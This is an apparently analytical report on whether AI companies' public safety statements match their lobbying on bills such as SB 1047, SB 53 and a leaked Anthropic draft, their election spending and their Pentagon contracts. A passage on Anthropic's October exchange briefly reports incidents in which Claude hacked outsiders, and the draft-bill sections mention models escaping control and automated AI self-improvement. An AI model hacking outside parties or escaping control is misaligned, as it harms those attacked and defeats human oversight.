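| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI's risks are serious | Reports its tests at release | Published Gemini 2.5 Pro's card about three weeks late | Yes, if speed mattered most |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI's risks are serious | Reports its tests at release | Published no system card for GPT-4.1 | Yes, if speed mattered most |
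| xAI | AI could destroy humanity | Tests carefully and reports the results | Published Grok 4's card six weeks late | Partly; haste explains the launch, but a card was cheap |

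## Whether lobbying matches public policy positions

An AI company that calls for regulation in general gives up nothing until a legislature writes a bill with duties and penalties. The company then has to decide whether it supports that bill, and it often puts its position on record in a letter, at a hearing or through a trade association's submission.

### Europe in 2023

In May 2023 Altman urged the US Senate to license powerful AI models and require outside audits. That year, according to the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The company argued that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a specific use. Under that proposal, a hospital that built a diagnostic tool on GPT-4 would have carried most of the legal burden.

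The two positions do not directly contradict each other, because Altman wanted licences for models above some capability threshold, while the Act's "high-risk" category was based on type of use. Still, OpenAI asked for heavier duties where nobody had drafted a bill, while seeking to lighten them in the one place where lawmakers were about to impose some.

Google DeepMind also wanted the EU to regulate applications instead of general-purpose models, and Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, made the case for Mistral, then only a few months old. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for the makers of general-purpose models in place of binding rules. The final AI Act kept binding duties but made them lighter for many open models.

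Mistral's lobbying fits what its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says in public. He has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", and believes some large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would keep out smaller competitors. He has since described European regulation as far from ideal but in a "workable state". Mistral's lobbying could have been predicted from his statements, but also from the company's size, since a startup with few lawyers has obvious reasons to prefer a code of conduct.

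### California's first attempt

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

OpenAI opposed the bill. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it argued that requirements such as third-party evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage. OpenAI also said that such rules belonged in federal law, which would make its opposition consistent with Altman's testimony the year before. But in 2025 Altman told Congress that requiring government approval for AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He said this at a federal hearing, so a preference for federal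 rules can't explain the change. The evidence about danger can't explain it either, because models had become more capable since his earlier testimony. By June 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress to require evaluations by a federal centre, so its position had moved twice in three years.

Google DeepMind and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Musk supported it in a post on X, although it would have covered xAI. His support took little effort, but it put him at odds with most of his industry.

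Anthropic's position on SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, changed as the legislature considered it. In July 2024 the company wrote that it would support the bill only if the sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it. Among other things, Anthropic wanted to remove the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred, and it opposed creating a state agency for frontier models. Wiener accepted many of the changes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

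In 2024 Anthropic objected to early enforcement, but in 2026 it asked for a power to block models before release, which may look inconsistent. Amodei argues in his June 2026 essay that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules were likely to create pointless work and miss the real dangers. Anthropic said much the same at the time, though any regulated company would make that argument.

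Company leaders' warnings about extinction from AI were a poor guide to how their companies lobbied on a California bill aimed at catastrophic risk. In May 2023, Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Amodei of Anthropic and two of xAI's co-founders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fifteen months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind opposed the bill, Anthropic gave it hedged approval after winning concessions, and only Musk of xAI plainly supported it. Meta, whose chief executive had not signed the statement, also opposed the bill.

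### Three states pass weaker laws

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener used their recommendations to rewrite his next bill, SB 53. Wiener announced in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the rewritten bill would make the largest developers disclose their safety practices. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

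OpenAI took no public stance on the bill, but it wrote to Newsom asking California to "harmonize" with federal and global frameworks instead of adding requirements. It argued that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. Google did not oppose the bill under its own name, but TechNet, a trade group that represents it, opposed the bill, arguing that its scope was too broad and that disclosure could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.

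Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the state traded away safety and liability provisions in the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed and was "not the limiting factor". Anthropic endorsed the bill when its larger rivals would not, which lends some support to his account.

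Anthropic's record on New York's RAISE Act is less flattering. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped pass it. The Future of Life Institute lists no position from Anthropic on the bill. In June 2025, just after the legislature approved it, Jack Clark wrote on X that the company had not taken a position. He worried that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support that December, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version close to California's law. Anthropic may have done more privately, but its public support came when the outcome was no longer in doubt. Meta opposed RAISE through three groups it belongs to or works with, and industry groups with ties to Google also opposed it.

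In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed Illinois's SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's had been in force since January, so a similar law in Illinois would add less burden for a company that already published a framework and reported incidents there. OpenAI's endorsement is a real change from its position on SB 1047, but it came once that added burden was small. OpenAI also stressed the value of a "common baseline" among states, which is close to what it had wanted from Newsom.

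| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE (2025) | SB 315 (2026) | Federal preemption (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed | No position until the governor signed it | Endorsed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance; asked for harmonisation | No position until the governor signed it | Endorsed | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | Opposed by a trade group | Opposed by trade groups | Opposed by a trade group | Called for federal leadership |
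| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Opposed by affiliated groups | Opposed by a trade group | Supported |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance |

Google's row needs some caution because a trade association speaks for many members, and one of them may disagree with a submission or never have read it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed SB 315, has both Google and Meta as members. But an association also lets a company fight a bill without signing the letter, and Google has not publicly distanced itself from any of these campaigns. In October 2023, Hassabis told the *Guardian* that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and its parent company, said at the Paris summit in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. Google's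 lobbying has followed Pichai's view more closely than Hassabis's.

The institute advised both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public-policy positions with their stated safety commitments. That advice is to be expected from a group that campaigns for strict rules, but the companies' recorded positions support it. The institute gave no such advice to Meta, whose lobbying already matches its public scepticism about regulation.

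### Preemption without a federal rule

Opponents of state AI laws tried to block them together, which was simpler than fighting each one separately. In June 2025, according to the Cato Institute, Republicans tried to add a ten-year moratorium on such laws to President Trump's main budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) predicted that the idea would return in another form, because the administration's AI Action Plan endorsed a more limited version and large technology companies would keep pushing for it.

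A moratorium on state AI laws came up again in talks about the annual defence bill. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, thought that attempt was unlikely to succeed and doubted anyone could design a deal that both industry and supporters of state regulation would accept. Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to preempt those that impose "undue burdens".

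OpenAI and Meta supported preemption throughout 2025, saying that a single national framework would be better for innovation than conflicting state rules. That may be true, but the moratorium contained no such framework. It would have stopped states from acting while requiring nothing of developers, so a company that believed AI needed regulation had good reason to oppose it.

Amodei did oppose it, arguing that states should keep the power to set transparency and safety standards. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a few months later, it wrote that it preferred one federal approach to frontier safety over a "patchwork of state regulations". The Future of Life Institute treats this as a departure from Anthropic's earlier stance. That seems too harsh, because a company can want a federal law and still refuse to give up state laws before one exists. Until October 2026, it was unclear how much state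 law Anthropic would give up, and for what sort of federal law.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. Senators from both parties were also negotiating, but in September they still disagreed about how far a law should go (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026).

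### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own. A spokesperson said the draft "represents the proposals" the company had been advocating since June (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

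Readers could therefore compare the draft with Amodei's June essay, in which he called for regulation modelled on aviation. The table compares them. The account of the draft draws on *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

| | Amodei's public proposal, June 2026 | The leaked draft |
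|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory third-party tests for models above a threshold of computing power | Independent evaluators periodically assess developers and their frontier models |
| Who evaluates | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; developers may pay them |
| Grounds for blocking a model | "Unacceptable risks" in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
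| Who decides | The government, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |

The draft has much in common with the essay. It requires third-party testing, lets the government seek to stop a model, and requires evaluators who find an imminent risk to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. It also bars developers from making an evaluator's payment depend on the results.

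The largest gap concerns the evaluators. In June Amodei wanted the government to authorise them and inspect them against certain standards, but under the draft Commerce could not set any standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects auditors in such a market to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A rule against paying for a particular result would not prevent this, because a developer could rehire a lenient firm and drop a strict one.

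The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, the three laws that Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass. Laws on child safety and civil rights would stay in force.

### Where critics thought the FRONTIER Act was stronger

Most of the critics wanted AI regulation and had often sided with Anthropic. Hashim, who writes the newsletter *Transformer*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act. Both bills require outside evaluators and treat most state laws in similar ways. But the FRONTIER Act sets standards or licensing requirements for evaluators, and it would be easier to use against a dangerous model.

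Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to a judge, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

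The draft bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make a model harder to block than under existing law. This is the most damaging criticism, because it means a bill presented as a safety measure could on balance reduce the government's power to act.

Hashim also objected that the draft was too rigid. Commerce could never define what counts as a safe model, so once states had lost their powers, only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. Amodei complained in his June essay that Congress can take several years to act, while AI changes radically in that time. Anyone who believes this should want a regulator that can update its rules, so the draft conflicts with Amodei's stated view of the technology, even setting aside his view of regulation.

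The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in places. Hashim credited it with good provisions on companies' security and ways to handle containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. Mowshowitz judged it stronger in some respects and weaker in others. He was not sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would preempt so much state law.

### The company's replies

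Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied on X to the critics. He said that congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's June proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything the company ultimately wants in law. He described the draft more modestly than the spokesperson had a few days earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces Cimino's reply and disputes it point by point.

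Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state safety laws only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard". He cited nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as fields where federal rules already displace state ones, and added that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left state laws in place. He conceded that the draft's wording was not precise enough and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz preferred this to an admission that Anthropic had meant the draft exactly as written, but he did not think the draft was a very strong standard.

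Cimino took the thresholds directly from California law and was willing to reconsider them. But California uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a company has to assess and report. Anthropic's draft used them to decide when a court could stop a model, and also required the danger to be imminent. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which killed nobody and is not known to have caused anything close to $1 billion in damage, might well not have met those conditions.

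The disagreement about courts was harder to settle. Cimino compared the blocking power to the government's powers over urgent workplace and chemical hazards, and said such a substantial power needs protection against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that even under the workplace safety law, an official can get a temporary order before the employer has been heard. He thought the government needed to be able to act at least that quickly on frontier models, because some mistakes with them would be permanent. He wanted it to take a dangerous model down before arguing the case.

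The government had recently used that method on Anthropic. Commerce's order in June took Fable 5 away from the company's customers for nearly three weeks, and Mowshowitz himself calls the government's handling of it "terrible" and ad hoc. He and Hashim think the draft came from a company more worried about enforcement against itself than about a general lack of enforcement. The experience explains why the draft involves a judge, which is consistent with Amodei's public calls, made before the order, for safeguards against political favouritism. It does not explain why evaluators should need no licence, or why states should lose their powers before a federal regulator can set standards.

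It is also unclear what the draft would have changed. Stanciuc reports that it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. Cimino says it would not have replaced the government's national security powers or export controls, which were the basis of the June order. If Cimino is right, the clause meant to protect developers from arbitrary orders would not have prevented the June order, the best-known example of one.

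In his October exchange with Calvin, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. The exchange also covered a letter in which Anthropic had told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained the incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, and that they were not evidence of "misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from that claim. The letter was more reassuring than Amodei's public statements at the time, which described such incidents as a reason to slow down.

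In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. These go well beyond both the leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act. Cimino had explained that ideas from Amodei's September essay were too new to turn into legal language. Preemption is not one of the five principles, so they don't specify how much state law a federal statute containing them should replace. The revised wording Cimino promised will be better evidence than the principles of what Anthropic would require in return for accepting preemption.

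### Election money in 2026

Campaign money is harder to reinterpret than a letter because it goes to people with voting records. But some of it comes from companies and some from their executives, and press accounts often fail to distinguish between the two.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the super PAC Leading the Future in 2025. It is the largest of the industry's political groups. The Future of Life Institute reports that the PAC raised more than $125 million and, by May 2026, had spent almost $16 million through two subsidiaries on candidates of both parties who support a national framework for AI. The PAC opposes what it calls "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release and liability requirements.

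Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million of their own money to Leading the Future in 2025, and the same amount to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, says the company itself does not directly fund any super PAC. The available evidence supports this, so it would be wrong to call Leading the Future OpenAI's super PAC.

The donations by OpenAI's president still matter for judging the company's statements. In June 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to require evaluations of the strongest models, while its president was helping to finance a group that fights mandatory testing. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a law OpenAI had said it supported.

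Brockman's personal donations, the measure that studies of chief executives' politics use, suggest that his beliefs about regulation are closer to Andreessen's than to those in OpenAI's policy papers. Other leaders at the company disagree with him, including Pachocki, who wants mandatory standards. But Brockman also joined Altman in November in proposing a limit on superintelligence. He may favour a national limit and object to state laws, or he may have changed his mind since 2025. A lawmaker trying to learn what OpenAI wants could reasonably give the $25 million more weight than either man's essays, since it affects who will write the laws.

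In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million of company money to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties in state and federal races. Groups connected with it supported Bores, who nonetheless later criticized Anthropic's leaked draft. The gift is what Amodei's public position would predict, and it was likely to annoy an administration that was already hostile to the company. The financial sacrifice was small. By August, Anthropic was taking in $20 million in less than three hours.

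Meta has also spent tens of millions of dollars of its own money through super PACs it set up to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. This spending, like its lobbying, is what one would expect from Zuckerberg's public statements on regulation.

### What support for regulation predicts

A company's stated opposition to regulation reliably predicts its lobbying. Meta and Mistral said they disliked strict rules for models, and they lobbied against such rules. This consistency is not very informative, because opposing the rules also served their commercial interests and nobody had much reason to doubt what they said.

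Stated support for regulation is a weaker guide to lobbying. Altman's call for licensing in 2023 did not predict OpenAI's position on SB 1047, and Hassabis's comparison with climate change did not predict Google's position on anything in the table. OpenAI's positions match the burden of each bill more closely than they match Altman's level of concern. OpenAI opposed the bill with liability and audits, stayed neutral on the first disclosure law, and endorsed a later one after it already had to comply with similar requirements. In 2026 it asked for federal evaluations. It would break this pattern if it backed a bill that included them and used standards it did not write.

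Amodei's statements were a better guide to his company's lobbying. Anthropic was the only developer in the table to endorse SB 53 before it became law, it opposed the moratorium when OpenAI and Meta wanted preemption, and it put company money behind candidates who favour regulation. His statements usually predicted which side Anthropic would take, but it asked for less than they suggested. In 2024 it got SB 1047 weakened before hesitantly supporting it. In 2026 it privately offered Congress a bill weaker than Amodei's published proposal. On the points critics cared about most, the bill was also weaker than one that two members of Congress had already introduced.

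That pattern fits the view that competition limits how far companies act on sincere beliefs somewhat better than it fits pure positioning. A company interested only in its image had little reason to fight the moratorium, which would have freed it from state rules without requiring anything in return. But competition can't explain the whole pattern, because a federal law would bind Anthropic's rivals too, and strict licensing of evaluators would not have put it at a disadvantage to OpenAI. The simpler explanation for its position on the licensing clause is that Anthropic, like other companies, prefers to choose its own evaluators.

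## Which governments and armed forces the companies agree to serve

AI companies have more control over which customers they accept than over whether the bills they back become law. Several of their leaders say that AI should strengthen democracies against autocracies, and that nobody should use it for mass surveillance or to kill without human control. If they act on these beliefs, their companies should turn down some profitable work from dictatorships, and occasionally some from their own government.

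### How the bans on military use ended

At the start of 2024, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic all had rules against at least some military work. Within about a year, all four had loosened them.

OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" applications until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase. It kept its ban on developing weapons or harming people. OpenAI said the broader wording would have ruled out useful work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to defend against drones.

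Meta's terms for its Llama models also banned military use, but Meta could hardly enforce the ban once it had published the weights. In early November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence. Days later, Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the spread of American open models would serve democratic values. The exception made practical sense, because the ban had failed to stop a Chinese military project while still restricting the Pentagon.

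Google gave up the most explicit promise. In 2018, employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse (Fortune, 2026). It then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed both pledges in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the change by saying that there was now a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. Hassabis and Musk had both personally signed a pledge in 2018 not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

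Anthropic expanded its government work more gradually. In June 2024 it began letting selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but kept its bans on weapons and malicious hacking. That November it announced a partnership with Palantir, which makes data software for armed forces and spy agencies. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

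All these changes are consistent with the belief that democracies should lead in AI, and China's progress gave the companies a real reason to revise their rules. But the changes also opened a market to them. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. A prediction based on the companies' published bans in 2023 would have been wrong about all four.

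### What the Pentagon demanded

Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing its use on another military platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

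Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. American agencies can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of someone's life. Allowing "all lawful uses" would therefore permit some of the surveillance he objected to.

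Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon worsened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. An Anthropic employee had contacted Palantir about the use of Claude in the raid, and a Palantir executive took this as disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had expressed no concerns to partners beyond routine technical discussions. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use of Claude.

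On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei did not, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage military systems. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, even though the supply chain label would imply that Claude was too dangerous to use.

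Amodei refused on 26 February. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he said the company would not knowingly supply a product that endangered soldiers and civilians. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable, but said the Pentagon had not accepted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for those that depended on it. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

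In defense of the government, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a commander cannot make plans that depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential tool. AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, is a think tank allied with Trump. Someone who believes in democracy might also prefer elected officials to decide how the army fights. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but poor reasons to punish Anthropic in its dealings with everyone else.

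### What the refusal cost

Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the health department stopped using Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about their own position. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that a lasting ban would reduce its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

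The two-year Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue Anthropic reported that February. The ban on contractors was a much bigger threat because Amazon and Google, which supply the computing power Anthropic needs to train and run Claude, both work for the Pentagon.

Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and set most of them aside on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that nobody had shown how the company could interfere with a model after delivering it. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations, then said that Anthropic was still designated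 a risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

A separate designation, under a 2018 law, still excluded Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on them. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the two judges in the majority, who had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude in training, so it could restrict what the military's software does. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive acts of subversion, not a contractor's open insistence on its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court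 to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

### The terms that rivals accepted

xAI agreed to "all lawful use" in classified systems before Anthropic's deadline (Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026)). It was also the only frontier developer making a full bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the pledge on autonomous weapons that Musk signed in 2018. OpenAI's part in the contest was limited to translating voice commands.

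OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, hours after Trump's order. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allows use for "all lawful purposes". Its weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and Pentagon policy does not ban autonomous weapons outright. OpenAI says the contract keeps today's rules in force even if the government later changes its policies.

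The surveillance clause was also weak at first. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass surveillance "misleading at best". On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data. This ban was close to what Amodei had wanted. The Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

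OpenAI argues that its protections are better than Anthropic's because they don't depend on a contract alone. It runs the models on cloud servers instead of handing them over, keeps its own safety filters, and involves staff with security clearances. It says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. A drone that has lost its radio link may need one, but a system that chooses targets from a data centre would not. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". The Intercept (2026) complained that the public has no way to check OpenAI's assurances. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms.

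Google followed in April with a classified Pentagon deal. The contract permits "any lawful government purpose" and states that the technology should not be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto (Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*). Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions," while a Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the limits. Management went ahead even though close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal. A staff revolt had ended Google's work on Maven in 2018.

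Google did withdraw from one project, a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. It withdrew in February, but this became public only in April, so Google probably didn't do it for publicity.

| Developer | Limits on classified military use | What the company can do if the military ignores them |
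|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (before the ban) | No lethal autonomous warfare; no mass surveillance of Americans | Enforce the contract; it cannot see or block individual uses |
| OpenAI | No deliberate domestic surveillance; no direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | Use its own filters and cleared staff to detect violations, and end the contract |
| Google | Says its models should not serve domestic mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons without human oversight | No veto, according to press reports |
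| xAI | None announced beyond the law | Nothing announced |

### How much the refusal reveals

Anthropic's refusal is among the best evidence that any frontier developer's beliefs guide its conduct. Hegseth had told Amodei two days earlier what he intended to do, so Amodei knew that refusing would probably harm the company. Amodei had also stated the belief beforehand, writing in January that democracies should draw a hard line against their own abuses of AI.

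The refusal is especially hard to reconcile with the view that competition overrides sincere beliefs. Hegseth had pointed out that other suppliers had raised no such objections, and xAI had already signed. On the day of that meeting, Anthropic published the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its pause commitment, partly because its rivals had made no equivalent promise. Anthropic may have matched its rivals on the pause but not on the Pentagon's terms because it would certainly have lost its place at the frontier during a long pause, whereas a court could lift the Pentagon's ban, as Lin partly did.

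Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Within days, Claude became the top free app in Apple's American store, and Altman conceded that OpenAI's hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which can only have helped its recruiting. Amodei could have foreseen some of this support, but probably not enough to outweigh the risk that Anthropic would lose several billion dollars and access to its suppliers' chips.

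The limits were also less absolute than they sounded. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them to request an exception. Talks on the wording continued after the ban, and on 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Lin thought the government might well have made a quiet deal once it had punished Anthropic in public. If she is right, Anthropic was punished partly for arguing in public, and might have kept most of its limits and been punished less if it had stayed silent. The appeals court attributed the exclusion to the refusal itself, which would make Anthropic's sacrifice a clearer sign that it believed in the limits.

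### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Claude was still in use during the transition period, reportedly as part of the Maven Smart System. Palantir built this targeting platform, which grew out of the project Google had left. The military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An American missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Next Web (2026).

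Amodei told Bloomberg in June that the strike was "a really terrible thing to happen". He said he didn't know what part Claude had played, because Anthropic has no access to the military's use of its models. But he said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, and that he thought a human had made the final decision.

These statements are hard to reconcile. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the limits are purely contractual and that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts. Amodei may have been told that a person approved the strike, or may have inferred it from how Maven is supposed to work, but Anthropic couldn't check. His belief that the company's limits held is therefore weaker evidence than his refusal in February, which anyone could observe.

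No public evidence contradicts him either. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* asks why the military used Claude to attack Iran with lethal autonomous weapons after Anthropic's stand against them. The question assumes that no person chose the targets, which nobody has shown. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Claude may have had nothing to do with the choice of the school.

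Suppose, though, that Claude helped put the school on a target list and an officer approved it. This would not have broken Anthropic's limit, because the weapon was not autonomous. But Anthropic set the limit because Claude makes mistakes and a mistaken target can kill innocent people, and that reason applies almost as well to a list that officers approve in a hurry. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers share such work, so each may have had much longer, but how long they have to review a target matters at least as much as whether they review it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that a person without a few seconds to think becomes a rubber stamp, and wants Congress to set a minimum review time.

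The limits are narrow in other ways too. The surveillance rule protects only Americans, and neither limit restricts which wars Claude may be used in. Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Someone who knew the two limits could have predicted the refusal in February, but knowing only the broader belief that AI should defend democracy, they might have wrongly expected Anthropic to object to the capture of a foreign president or to ask for a say after Minab.

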